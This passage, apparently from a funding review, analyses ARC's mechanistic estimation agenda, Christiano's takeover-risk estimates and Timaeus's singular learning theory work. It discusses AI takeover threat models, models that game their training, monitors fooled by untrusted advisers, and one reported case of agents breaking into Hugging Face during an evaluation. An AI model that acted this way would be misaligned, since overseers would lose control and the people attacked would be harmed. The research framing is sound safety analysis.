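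Proving that a good explanation exists does not help unless someone can find the explanation, so ARC has a second version of the principle, called "train and explain". In this version, an explaining algorithm runs alongside training, observes every step, and builds the explanation as training builds structure in the weights. The algorithm must finish within a fixed multiple of the training time. If it took as long as training, a developer would pay double, which ARC considers a small price for avoiding a catastrophe.

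### From watching training to a safer model

The *Mike's-Eye View* describes the procedure that ARC hopes these ideas will eventually make possible:

1. An algorithm monitors training and detects new structure as it forms in the weights.
2. It converts the structure into advice for a mechanistic estimator.
3. The estimator combines the advice with a description of the inputs that the model will meet, and estimates how often the model will cause a catastrophe.
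4. The developer trains the model to lower that estimate until it is acceptably small.

The third step requires a definition of catastrophe. One option is to have a team of AI models investigate each output at length. This detector would be too slow to check every output of a deployed model, but an estimator could analyse the model and the detector together as one computation. During training, a second process could search for the kinds of input that make the estimate highest, so that the model learns to behave well on those too.

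Ordinary training cannot penalise an event that never occurs during training. If the estimator detected from the weights how the event could happen, training could still make it less likely.

ARC expects the explanations to be about as large and incomprehensible as the networks themselves, so people would probably never read them. Only the estimator has to be able to use them, whereas most other interpretability research aims for a partial explanation that a human can understand.

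### Cumulant propagation in a small network

ARC's most successful estimator so far works on multilayer perceptrons, one of the simplest kinds of neural network. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and, in the standard version, replaces negative results with zero (an operation called ReLU). The estimator tracks statistics called cumulants, which describe all the neurons' values, from layer to layer without running the network on any input. The first cumulant is the mean and the second is the variance, or the covariance when it involves two neurons. Higher cumulants describe lopsidedness, heavy tails and relationships among several neurons at once.

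A toy network with two inputs is enough to show the steps. The inputs are independent, and each is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1.

1. The first hidden neuron adds 0.6 of one input to 0.8 of the other, so its sum has a variance of 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. The second neuron uses weights of 0.8 and −0.6. Its sum also has a variance of 1, and the covariance of the two sums is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0.
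2. ReLU cuts off the negative half of each bell curve. Each neuron's output then has a mean of about 0.40 and a variance of about 0.34.
3. A neuron in the next layer subtracts the second output from the first. The difference has a mean of 0 and a variance of about 0.68.
4. This neuron also applies ReLU. If the difference followed a bell curve, the final mean would be about 0.329.

The true mean is 0.282, so the estimate is about 17% too high. The last step causes the error because the difference does not follow a bell curve. It is exactly zero a quarter of the time, when both neurons are off, and its tails are heavier than a bell curve's. Adding the fourth cumulant, which measures heavy tails, lowers the estimate to 0.313 and the error to 11%. In a wide network, each neuron sums hundreds of values, which brings its distribution much closer to a bell curve, so the early cumulants give a better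 approximation. ARC tracks more cumulants when it needs more precision and has more computing power available.

### Results on language models and random networks

ARC introduced cumulant propagation in 2022, but its strong results on random networks came only after ARC had run experiments on language models. In 2024 Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tried to estimate the probability of rare outputs from small transformers with one to four layers. Transformers are the type of network behind current language models. In *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* (2024), ARC reports that their method based on heuristic explanations did better than naive sampling, but not better than methods based on red-teaming, which search for inputs that produce the rare output.

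Searching can fail when the dangerous input is too hard to find. *Competing with sampling* mentions a model that acts catastrophically when it sees the factors of a particular 2,048-bit number. Nobody knows how to factorise the number, so no search would find the trigger, but somebody might later discover the factors and show them to the model. This argument for ARC's approach is theoretical, however, and searching worked better on the models that Wu and Hilton tested.

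The 2026 results on random networks are stronger. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a version of cumulant propagation that estimates the average output of multilayer perceptrons with random weights and bell-curve inputs. The researchers compared it with Monte Carlo sampling, which runs the network on many random inputs and averages the results. They proved that, for a network of fixed depth with *n* neurons in each layer, their algorithm reaches a similar error *n* times faster. The theorem applies to sufficiently wide networks but does not specify how wide they must be.

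They therefore also tested networks with four hidden layers and a width of 256. Their best algorithms beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, and in some cases needed less than a hundredth as many arithmetic operations for the same error. For rare events, the algorithm used about as much arithmetic as *N* sampled runs and sometimes estimated probabilities a hundred times smaller than 1/*N* to within 30%, a level at which sampling is essentially useless. This is the most relevant result for ARC's safety case, since it rules out the worry that the method achieves low average error by ignoring rare events.

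The method is often slower than sampling in wall-clock time, because ARC made no serious attempt to optimise the code for its hardware. It also performs worse on deeper networks. ARC trained one network to imitate another using only the method's estimates, but this did not outperform ordinary training.

The largest limitation is that the weights were random. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so it has none of the structure that makes a trained model useful or dangerous. ARC compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction, which proves a claim for the first step and then shows that each step leads to the next. The result is a base case because every network starts training with random weights. For the inductive step, ARC still lacks an algorithm that updates the estimator's advice after each training step. The base case is often the easy part of an induction,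 and ARC expects the inductive step to be much harder.

### Results on tiny trained networks

The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (2026) shows how difficult trained networks are to understand. It is a public collection of models with 8 to 1,408 parameters (adjustable numbers), trained on simple algorithmic tasks. ARC has spent most time on models that find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

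| Parameters | Length of list | Accuracy | What ARC achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | About 99.99% | Full understanding; far cheaper than sampling |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less full understanding; roughly matches sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Partial understanding; no estimate that competes with sampling |

For the 10-parameter model, the researchers worked out by hand that the network divides the inputs into six regions. The network is always right in four of them, and in the other two it errs only when the numbers are almost equal. From this they calculated an error rate of about one in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to be as precise.

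ARC used a test called surprise accounting to decide whether it had explained everything. The test measures in bits how much luck remains unexplained, so a fact with a one-in-eight chance of being true adds three bits. Checking the signs and sizes of the parameters added 14 bits. Comparing two coefficients in each of the four accurate regions added another 4, and two near-equalities, each accurate to one part in 2,048, added 22. An explanation is complete if the total is no more than the number of bits of selection that training applied to the model. ARC thinks the total of 40 bits plausibly meets this standard.

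Checking regions one by one is impractical in larger models, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. In the 432-parameter model, the researchers identified what 5 of the 16 hidden neurons do. These neurons track the largest number seen so far, or the largest with one item left out, which is a sensible way to find the second largest. Most of the other 11 have denser connections, and the researchers could not explain them in the same way. They also designed a larger network by hand that uses this strategy and is right 99% of the time, but could not show that the trained network does too. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to match sampling on this model. Large language models have billions of parameters and can easily do the tasks in AlgZoo.

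ARC has also opened part of the problem to outsiders. The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) invites contestants to estimate the average outputs of random networks with a width of 256 and eight hidden layers, twice the depth in ARC's own experiment. The later rounds have a total prize fund of at least $100,000. AIcrowd's *Problem Setup*, from the company that runs the contest, gives the scoring rule. It multiplies an entry's squared error by the fraction of the computing budget it uses, with a minimum of a tenth, so an equally accurate method that uses half the computing power gets half the score. (A lower score is better.)

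Contestants may use sampling, but ARC strongly expects the best possible algorithms to avoid it, so the contest tests one of ARC's beliefs. If entries based on sampling keep winning after serious effort, that will count against ARC's approach in the setting where it should work most easily. A win for a mechanistic method would show that ARC can improve its base case, but would provide little evidence about trained networks.

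In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) divides the agenda into the bet that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation and the bet that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. He considers the second much riskier. In the discussion of his post that August, he said that ARC "can't yet succeed even for the simplest networks", and that explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone. The two smallest models have been analysed by hand, but these analyses don't really meet ARC's goal of a method that finds explanations automatically and keeps working as networks grow.

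### Matolcsi's objection: what needs explaining?

Matolcsi left ARC because he had become very sceptical that the agenda could work, and he explained why in a series of posts in spring 2025. ARC supported him in writing the posts and drew attention to them on its blog.

Matolcsi was most worried about facts that a network has absorbed from its data. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because the two words usually appear together. Nothing inside the network explains why a man of that name became president, so an explanation has to accept the pattern as a brute fact. But if an explanation can include brute facts, it could also include "the model behaves well when asked to", which would hide the deception that ARC wants to find. Matolcsi did not see how to decide which brute facts to allow.

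Trying to explain everything would cause the opposite problem. A model might learn that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without learning the law that connects them. An algorithm that looked for the deepest explanation could use up its computing budget rediscovering gravity before it reached anything related to safety. In 2025 ARC hoped to direct the search towards the important behaviours, an approach it called capacity allocation. Matolcsi thought this was crucial but saw no workable plan for it.

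ARC changed its plan in its 2026 reply. It now aims to explain all the learned structure in a purely computational system, and accepts brute facts only about the outside data. In 2025 its researchers might have accepted as a brute fact that a chess queen is worth nine pawns. They now want to use the rules and the networks involved to derive how much losing the queen lowers a program's chance of winning, and to do this more accurately than they could by playing games with the same amount of computation. The explanation no longer needs to include unstructured details, because the estimator handles them by running for longer. ARC therefore believes it no longer needs capacity allocation.

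This answers the objection about where to draw the line, at least for systems with no outside data. If ARC cannot explain a chess program, it can no longer attribute the failure to a regularity that has no explanation. But ARC is now promising more, and it acknowledges that the changes make the agenda look a lot more ambitious. The changes do not resolve Matolcsi's doubt about whether anybody can find such explanations with reasonable effort, and the 432-parameter model is some evidence that he was right to raise it.

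### Real-world inputs

The experiments on random networks use inputs drawn from a known bell curve, but a deployed chatbot receives whatever its users type. Reasoning about the weights can't reveal, for example, how many users will ask for help with homework, so ARC accepts that it must learn such facts from examples. It defends this exception by arguing that training has shaped the model's weights to produce behaviour that looks good to people, and possibly fools them, while nothing has shaped the outside world in that way. An observer can therefore trust samples of the world while remaining suspicious of samples of the model's behaviour.

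Knowing something about the shape of the data can also greatly reduce the number of examples an estimate needs. Suppose that inputs follow a bell curve with a variance of 1 and an unknown mean, and that a model fails whenever the input is above 4. If the true mean is 0, the model fails on about 32 inputs in a million. One could estimate this rate by counting failures, or by using the examples to estimate the mean and then calculating how much of the curve lies above 4. The second method needs about 1,800 times fewer examples for the same accuracy.

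Almost all of that saving comes from assuming the bell curve holds far from the mean, where there are hardly any examples to check it against. Conversations with users are much less regular than a bell curve. Some users will be attackers who choose their inputs to cause a failure, which weakens the argument that nothing in the outside world is trying to deceive the estimator. ARC makes an exception to this argument for data poisoning, in which somebody plants harmful examples in the training data. It says it has spent very little time on real-world data, although the problem has recently become a set of bounded technical questions.

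### The obfuscation problem

Cryptography gives a reason to think that no one could do what ARC wants with a finished model. Most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible, meaning that any program can be scrambled so that an observer with realistic computing power learns nothing from the code beyond what the program does. If a model's weights were scrambled this way, a mechanistic estimator would have no advantage over running the model. Training isn't designed to scramble weights, but ARC wants methods that work in the worst case, so it can't assume that all networks will be easy to read.

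ARC's answer is to watch the training process, which is the reason for the first step of its procedure. Training changes the weights a little at a time, so an algorithm that recorded each piece of structure as it appeared would not have to recover it from the finished network. The obfuscation result concerns finished code, so it does not rule this out. The plan may still fail, because the algorithm would have to recognise each new structure as it formed, with little compute.

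ARC's method would need access from the beginning of training, so it could not certify a model that a company had already trained. Matolcsi pointed out that companies might stop training models from scratch and keep refining an old one, in which case ARC might have to ask them to train a new one. The estimator also cannot check whether its explanation is true. In the "train and explain" version, ARC relies instead on a guarantee that the explaining algorithm is accurate on average over the randomness in training.

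### Parts that ARC calls undeveloped

A catastrophe detector that looks only at results can be fooled. ARC's proposed remedy, mechanistic anomaly detection, is to explain why outputs normally look safe and then flag any output that looks safe for a different reason. If a security camera usually shows a diamond because the diamond is there, an identical picture from a tampered camera would count as an anomaly. Training could then penalise both detected catastrophes and anomalies.

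The *Mike's-Eye View* acknowledges that nobody has turned this hope into a precise mathematical conjecture. Its author cannot say how the method would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can, though many colleagues are still optimistic. The work is mostly on hold. Without this work, even a perfect estimator would only predict how often the detector will raise an alarm, and a capable model might cause harm without triggering it.

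ARC has also done little recent work on what a model should be trained to do once the tools exist. The *Mike's-Eye View* calls this the most neglected part of the agenda. One difficulty is rewarding a model for improving a user's situation without also rewarding it for persuading the user that things have improved. It will be years before ARC can test methods for doing this.

ARC is only slightly further along in moving from random networks to trained ones. Its researchers' best guess is that advice should be a compressed description of the network, perhaps a short program that could have generated it. They have no non-trivial example that they fully understand. ARC says that finding good examples on simple models would be a huge win, and that continued failure to find them would be "a huge red flag".

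## The odds Paul Christiano gives for ARC

Unlike Open Philanthropy, which did not publish the chance of success its committee assumed when it funded MIRI, Paul Christiano has published his estimate for ARC. In *Returning to ARC*, which announced his return as executive director on 4 August 2026, he gave ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He estimated that ARC's work over the next few years would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of per cent, for example from 20% to 19.6%. He also explained much of the reasoning behind these figures, so readers can check which assumptions matter most.

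Christiano is well informed but not neutral. He founded ARC, much of the agenda is his own, and the post also advertises jobs there. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. According to his website, he was later technical lead at the US AI Safety Institute and its successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which he still advises. In September 2026 he joined the board of the non-profit that controls OpenAI (Axios, *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board*). The OpenAI Foundation says that he also sits on its safety and security committee, is a non-voting observer on the company's board, and, in his government role, stays out of OpenAI matters and model evaluations. In 2016 he was the most optimistic of Open Philanthropy's advisers about MIRI, which is a small reason to be cautious about his optimism here.

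### Why existing methods might fail together

Christiano gives a 20–30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. By "break down" he means that developers could no longer use them to get competitive work out of an AI system without the system taking over. He does not count today's misbehaviour as a breakdown, because he believes that current models won't take over and that developers could push existing methods much harder than they do.

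Christiano argues that most current research could fail at the same time. Many researchers study how training produces misaligned behaviour so that they can change the training to prevent it. That work fails if very capable models always learn to do whatever training rewards, regardless of the details of the training setup. Other researchers build monitoring and restrictions to stop takeover attempts. He says even optimists about this work typically expect it to fail once people cannot recognise a malicious action that an untrusted adviser points out to them. A third group tries to detect misalignment. Detecting it can persuade people to act, but if better training and better safeguards have both stopped working, the main remaining response is to slow down.

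The 20–30% estimate depends heavily on this correlation. If three approaches each had a 30% chance of failing and their failures were independent, all three would fail only 2.7% of the time (0.3³). If they always failed together, all three would fail 30% of the time. For three equally risky, independent approaches to all fail 25% of the time, each would need about a 63% chance of failing.

Christiano's reasons mostly explain why similar methods would fail together. They are less convincing about why retraining and monitoring should fail at the same point, although a sufficiently capable model could defeat both. A later remark also suggests that the correlation is imperfect. According to Patel's summary in *Paul Christiano* (2026), an interview from November, Christiano gives no single current approach better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. If the approaches always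 succeeded or failed together, the chance of them all failing would be at least 50%. Either some of the failures are independent, or he had become more pessimistic since August, or the two statements refer to different levels of AI.

### Why prepare a backup now

If existing methods fail together, another method of the same kind adds little, even if it looks likely to work today. Christiano calls ARC's approach the most promising single backup plan. He thinks its methods would probably work even if competitive training always produced models that game their training, because ARC would penalise a model for how it would behave in situations that developers cannot test.

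Developers could instead wait until the old methods fail and look for new ones then. Christiano expects them to have months or years for this, not decades, and thinks a delay as long as four years is less likely than not. Immediate threats would take up much of people's attention then. AI systems would help with the research, but people might struggle to check AI-written solutions to unfamiliar problems quickly enough to rely on them. He also doubts that the failure would teach researchers much. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. In his view, a model that tried to take over the US government could be doing the same thing with more skill.

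Christiano argues that early work can stay relevant by citing his own 2016 description of what powerful AI would look like, which he thinks describes 2026 well, though this is a single forecast that he selected himself. His forecasts of speed have done worse. In an earlier interview with Patel, he gave timelines of 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. By November 2026 he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about a third if developers do not slow down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him as saying that his most obvious error was expecting slower progress. For a research programme with a deadline, predicting the speed of progress matters as much as predicting the kind of AI.

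### From two assumptions to a 10% chance

ARC's two main assumptions are that good explanations exist and that finding them is feasible. Christiano considers the first very likely but gives the second less than even odds. His hope for the second comes from the history of mathematics, in which people have discovered thousands of phenomena by hand and reliably explained them by hand. Gradient descent now discovers much more complex behaviour, so perhaps it could also discover the explanations. The mathematical precedent is encouraging, but it comes from phenomena simple enough for people to notice.

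Even if both assumptions are true, ARC could still fail. Its ambitious goals require an automatic, efficient way to explain trained models, an extension to models trained on real-world data, and estimates good enough to answer questions that sampling cannot. If "very likely" means 90% and "less than even" means 45%, there is about a 40% chance that both assumptions are true. An overall chance of 10% then implies that, if they are true, ARC has a one in four chance of doing the rest in time. That seems generous, given that ARC cannot yet explain a network with 432 parameters. But Christiano has not moved far from the estimate. In October, BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”* reported that he put ARC's chance of success closer to 10% than to 50%, and thought its research probably would not fundamentally change people's ability to control AI.

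### What the 0.4 points require

A fall in risk from 20% to 19.6% is 0.4 percentage points, or 2% of the original risk. If ARC has a 10% chance of success and all the benefit comes from success, then success must reduce the risk by ten times as much, or 4 points. This counts only the benefit that would not have happened without ARC's present work. If there were a 50% chance that somebody else would have found the same methods in time, success would have to reduce the risk by 8 points, from 20% to 12%. If that chance were 20%, the reduction would have to be 5 points.

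Christiano writes that success would cut takeover risk "by a lot" and that working now "significantly increases" the chance of it. He does not put a number on either. The following calculation fills the gaps with invented values that reproduce his total:

- Existing methods break down: 25%, the middle of his range.
- AI takes over if they do: 40% (invented).
- Share of that risk that ARC's success would remove: 80% (invented).
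- ARC succeeds: 10%, his estimate.
- Counterfactual share, the part of the benefit that depends on ARC's present work: 50% (invented).

Multiplying the inputs gives 0.25 × 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.004, or 0.4 percentage points. The table changes one input at a time.

| Input changed | From | To | Reduction in takeover risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.40 points |
| Existing methods break down | 25% | 20% | 0.32 points |
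| Existing methods break down | 25% | 30% | 0.48 points |
| AI takes over if they do | 40% | 20% | 0.20 points |
| Share of that risk removed | 80% | 40% | 0.20 points |
| ARC succeeds | 10% | 1% | 0.04 points |
| Counterfactual share | 50% | 10% | 0.08 points |

Using either end of Christiano's range for the first input changes the result by only a fifth. The chance of success matters far more, because nobody has the experience to distinguish a 10% chance from a 1% chance for work like this. The counterfactual share is also very uncertain. Christiano regards ambitious interpretability research, which aims to explain networks well enough to train against the explanation, as quite similar to ARC's agenda but less likely to succeed. If it did succeed, less of the benefit would depend on ARC. Halving all five inputs would reduce the benefit to about 0.01 points.

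His total also includes some smaller paths to impact, which he does not list. If they supplied 0.1 of the 0.4 points, the main path would need to supply only 0.3. The discussion under Matolcsi's *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025) suggests what they might be. Despite his doubts, Matolcsi saw a decent chance that the agenda would produce some useful empirical technique. One of ARC's researchers hoped for a formal framework that people could convincingly apply to neural networks, even if the larger safety plan failed. The researcher later agreed that any realistic safety use would still have to deal with the facts a model absorbs from its data, which is also an obstacle for the main path.

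The 20% is only an example, and Christiano has since described the danger in stronger terms. In his November lectures, published in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he called a takeover something like a coin flip if developers build AI as fast as they can. He hoped the probability would be much lower in practice, but thought the risk would stay exceptionally high even with realistic policy responses. Cutting a 50% risk by 2% would lower it by one percentage point. But faster progress would also give ARC less time. If that halved ARC's chance of success, the benefit would be 0.5 points, close to the original figure.

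Reducing the risk by even 0.4 percentage points would be a lot for one small organisation. Christiano argues that if every safety project with similar resources were as promising, some would succeed and the total risk would fall greatly. Twenty independent projects that each removed 2% of the remaining risk would lower the total from 20% to about 13.4%.

### Is the risk where ARC can reduce it?

ARC's backup is most useful if existing methods break down, but much of the danger may come from developers applying methods badly that are good enough in principle, perhaps because they are in a hurry. Christiano thinks this is fairly likely to lead to a takeover, and calls it "one of the main arguments against working on a project like ARC".

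With the invented values above, breakdown accounts for 25% × 40%, or 10 of the 20 points of takeover risk, and badly applied methods account for the other 10. A project that was certain to reduce those other 10 points by 4% would do as much good as Christiano expects from ARC, without needing a mathematical breakthrough.

He accepts that technical people should work on this part of the problem by default. But he replies that the large majority of alignment researchers already work on existing methods, and he thinks the safety community undervalues projects like ARC. That is a good reason to fund some backup work, but it doesn't mean the next grant should go to ARC, because a field can employ many people and still neglect its most useful tasks. ARC's tools might also help developers apply existing methods well. If ARC's success halved the risk from bad application too, the expected benefit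 would rise from 0.40 to 0.65 points.

### Are existing methods doing any work?

Some readers of the post thought Christiano judged current methods too favorably. One argued that most of what companies call alignment is ordinary reinforcement learning (training by reward) with hand-adjusted rewards, and that no technique in use has a chance of working on much more capable systems. The same reader pointed out that the recent cybersecurity incidents seemed to occur at similar rates in all models, although developers had invested very different amounts in alignment.

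Christiano replied that existing techniques, as he uses the term, include adjusting the training tasks, training on documents about the intended behaviour and running simple AI monitors. He gives them better odds than the critic does, but did not think the difference worth arguing about in that discussion. The difference matters to a funder because a 75% chance of breakdown, with the other values unchanged, would triple ARC's expected benefit to 1.2 points.

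Others think Christiano is too pessimistic. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, from March 2026, describes Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher who quit his safety job thinking current strategies would be enough. He argues that developers can fail at alignment many times and learn from each mistake, since no single new model will gain a decisive advantage. David Dalrymple, a programme director at ARIA, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Extinction is narrower than takeover, so his figure is not directly comparable with Christiano's. If the chance of breakdown were 5%, ARC's benefit would fall to 0.08 points. These views predate the attack on Hugging Face, but the attack does not settle the disagreement, because developers might still learn to prevent the next one.

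### Does an explanation show what people want?

Another reader objected that even a complete explanation of a model's computation would not show whether it did what people wanted. Whether an employee has done what a manager intended depends on the purpose of the request, the manager's mistakes, the effects on others and what changed in the meantime. The reader's point was that an AI system's weights do not contain the corresponding facts, just as the employee's head does not contain these.

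Christiano can avoid part of this problem because preventing a takeover does not require a full account of what humans want. Users would use his estimator to find the probability that something would look horribly wrong if people investigated an incident. That probability should rise sharply when a takeover attempt begins, though the estimator would never report that a model is "trying" to take over. The method would miss a takeover that an investigation could fail to detect. A better question might be what people would find if they first shut down all the AI and then investigated at the most revealing moment. Christiano thinks that answering such questions would achieve most of what ARC wants, but concedes that it would be "far from bulletproof".

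The reply is convincing for obvious catastrophes but much less so for subtle ones. If ARC could predict only the harms that an investigator would recognise, success might remove less than 80% of the risk in the calculation above. If it removed 40%, the benefit would be 0.2 points.

A reader also raised a risk that the post does not mention. A greatly compressed explanation of how a model performs a mental task might help developers build more capable AI at lower cost. This is less likely because ARC expects its explanations to be about as large as the networks themselves, but a complete valuation would still subtract something for the risk.

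### How soon ARC could learn that it has failed

Christiano believes that if the bet fails, there is a significant probability that ARC will find out within 6–12 months, between February and August 2027. Stopping early could make the bet much cheaper. Suppose ARC plans to work for three years, but half of all failures become clear after one year and lead it to stop. With a 90% chance of failure, the expected project length is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3) = 2.1 years, which saves 30% of the cost.

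On the same assumptions, a first year without a clear failure would raise ARC's chance of success from 10% to about 18%. Of all cases, 10% would end in success and 45% in a failure that was not yet clear after a year, which gives 0.10/0.55. This holds only if ARC's researchers would recognise failure and admit it. MIRI took about four years to give up on its main project.

Christiano's forecast does not include a result that would make ARC give up the whole agenda, so it is not yet a stopping rule. He has said ARC is prepared to abandon any method that does not scale as well as training does. He also expects that if ARC fails, it will probably fail even in well-defined settings such as a Python interpreter, where unpredictable outside data could not explain the failure. A funder could turn these remarks into a rule by agreeing with ARC in advance on a test, such as matching sampling on the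 432-parameter model by August 2027.

By 12 November, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had announced little progress, and the newest post on its blog was still the June account of its agenda. Christiano has answered questions about the revised plan, and commented under the *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* post that ARC's answers are now bolder and easier to prove wrong, which should help it succeed or fail faster. He has not announced a new result on trained networks, but three months is too short for the lack of news to count for much. One reader claims to have calculated the accuracy of the 432-parameter model exactly from its weights, but the code is private and an AI model wrote the summary, so the claim does not yet show that anyone has reached the milestone.

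### What the bet costs

Christiano compares ARC with "similarly-resourced" projects, but the post gives no budget and names no funders. ARC plans to grow rapidly, so its past spending would be a poor guide to what it will spend. Christiano has written that ARC returned FTX-linked money to the failed cryptocurrency exchange's bankruptcy estate in November 2023. The prize fund for ARC's estimation contest, at least $100,000, is also public, but it does not show what the research costs.

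A funder needs to know ARC's budget to judge whether 0.4 points is good value. If ARC spent $10 million a year for three years (an invented figure), each percentage point of risk reduction would cost $75 million. Stopping early in half of the failures would lower the expected spending to $21 million and the cost per point to about $53 million. Both costs per point are averages over all of ARC's work. An extra grant could reduce risk less per dollar if ARC's existing staff would make most of the progress without it, or more if the main obstacle were a shortage of researchers or computing power.

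## Timaeus: reading a network through the geometry of its training

ARC's plan needs an algorithm that detects structure in a network as it forms during training. Timaeus, a research group founded in October 2023, has pursued a similar aim with different mathematics. It uses singular learning theory (SLT), which Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many parameter settings give the same function. Timaeus hopes to use the shape of the loss around a network's weights to infer what the network has learned, and then choose training data that produces safer structure. Daniel Murfet, who gave up a tenured post in pure mathematics, has directed the research. In 2026 Timaeus merged with Resolution, a larger alignment organisation, as Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445* reported.

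### Fit against complexity

The loss measures how badly a network predicts its training data. One can picture it as a landscape in which each point is a setting of the weights and the height is the loss. Classical statistics mostly deals with regular models, in which every setting gives different predictions and the ground curves upwards in all directions from the best one. Neural networks are singular models, in which different settings can give the same predictions. For example, if a tiny network multiplies its input by *a* and then by *b*, only the product matters, so 2 × 3 and 1 × 6 give the same function. The best settings then form a curve along a valley floor instead of a single point.

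SLT describes how a Bayesian learner would treat such valleys. This learner never picks a single setting. It starts with a spread of probability over all settings and shifts it towards those that predict the data well. The resulting distribution is the posterior. The share of the posterior that falls in a region depends on the region's free energy, which Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, take from Watanabe's work. For large *n*, it is approximately

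*F* ≈ *nL* + *λ* log *n*

Here *n* is the number of training examples and *L* is the average loss per example at the region's lowest point, so *nL* is the total loss there. The learning coefficient *λ* measures the solution's complexity, which the formula weights by the natural logarithm of *n*. Lowering the free energy by one unit makes a region about 2.7 times as probable. The full formula also has a smaller term in log log *n* and a remainder that stays bounded as *n* grows.

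The coefficient *λ* describes how quickly the volume of low-loss settings near a minimum shrinks as the loss threshold tightens. The volume of nearby settings with loss within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly like ε^*λ* as ε goes to zero.

Suppose a model has one weight, *w*, and moving it away from zero adds *w*² to the loss. The added loss is below ε when *w* lies between −√ε and √ε, a range whose width is proportional to ε^(1/2), so *λ* is 1/2. If the added loss is *w*⁴ instead, the valley is flatter at the bottom, the width is proportional to ε^(1/4), and *λ* is 1/4. With a million examples, log *n* is about 13.8, so the complexity term is about 6.9 for the first valley and 3.5 for the second. If both fit the data equally well, the flatter one has a free energy about 3.5 lower and is about 32 times as probable, ignoring the remainder.

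In a regular model, each of the *d* weights adds 1/2 to *λ*, for a total of *d*/2. A weight that has no effect on the output adds nothing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes a low *λ* as low complexity and high degeneracy, because many nearby settings of the weights work almost as well.

Fit matters more relative to complexity as data accumulate. Suppose the flatter solution fits slightly worse, by 0.00001 per example. With 100,000 examples, its total fit is worse by 1 unit, but its complexity penalty is 2.9 units smaller, so it is still more probable. With a million examples, its fit is worse by 10 units and its complexity penalty is only 3.5 units smaller, so the sharper solution is more probable. The switch comes at about 317,000 examples. Timaeus's researchers expected networks to change similarly during ordinary training, moving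 in stages from simple solutions to more complex and accurate ones. They call the study of how networks change through these stages developmental interpretability.

### Estimating the local learning coefficient

A trained network sits in one particular valley, so Timaeus measures the local learning coefficient (LLC), which considers only settings near the trained weights. The LLC stays the same under any smooth change of coordinates, as *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) explains, whereas simpler measures of flatness can change if someone merely rescales the weights. Mathematicians know the exact coefficient for a few kinds of network, such as deep linear ones. For some three-layer networks they have only upper bounds, according to *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026). For language models, researchers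 have to estimate it by sampling:

1. They start at the trained weights and record the loss.
2. They take many small steps. Each step follows the slope downhill, adds random noise and pulls the weights back towards the start.
3. They average the loss over these steps, subtract the starting loss and multiply by *nβ*, a number that sets how strongly the sampler favours low loss.

If *nβ* is 1,000 and the pull is negligible, the average excess loss in the *w*² valley settles at 0.0005, and multiplying that by 1,000 gives 1/2. In the *w*⁴ valley it settles at 0.00025, which gives 1/4.

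Early in 2025, Timaeus reported that it had checked the method against exact values where they were known. It also found that a few hundred samples often gave consistent estimates even for large models, though consistent estimates can all be wrong in the same way. In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, Lakkapragada (2025) tested the theory on small models and recovered some known scaling laws but found deviations from others.

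*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) describes several ways the estimate can go wrong. The sampler's pull towards its starting point can hide a real constraint. If the pull is exactly as strong as the loss's curvature, a direction that should count as 1/2 counts as only 1/4, the same as a direction that really is flatter. If the trained weights are not at a minimum, the sampler can find lower losses nearby and the estimate can come out negative, which is impossible for the true coefficient.

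The sampler may also move too far from the trained model. Ji and colleagues at UCLA tested Pythia-1B, a billion-parameter open language model. The standard sampler moved the weights by several times their typical size and changed the model's predictions, so it was no longer exploring the solution that training had found. A pull toward the trained weights strong enough to prevent this left the data with almost no influence on the samples.

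When the team kept the samples close by other means, ordinary curvature explained nearly the whole estimate, and at one setting the correction for everything else was about 0.03%. The estimate also kept rising as they gave the loss more weight, because there was no clear gap between directions that mattered and those that didn't. An LLC reported for a large model therefore depends partly on the sampler's settings. Comparing two estimates made with the same settings is safer than relying on either alone.

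### What the measurements found

Timaeus's early experiments tested the general prediction that networks learn in stages and that the LLC can reveal them. Timaeus co-founder Jesse Hoogland and his colleagues trained a two-layer transformer with 3 million parameters on ordinary text for 50,000 steps. Each layer had eight attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between words.

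The LLC divided training into five stages, and some of the boundaries between them did not show in the loss. The network learned common word pairs early. Later it learned induction, which means predicting "cat" after "the" if "the cat" has already appeared in the text. The researchers had predicted that there would be stages, but they worked out what happened in each one afterwards.

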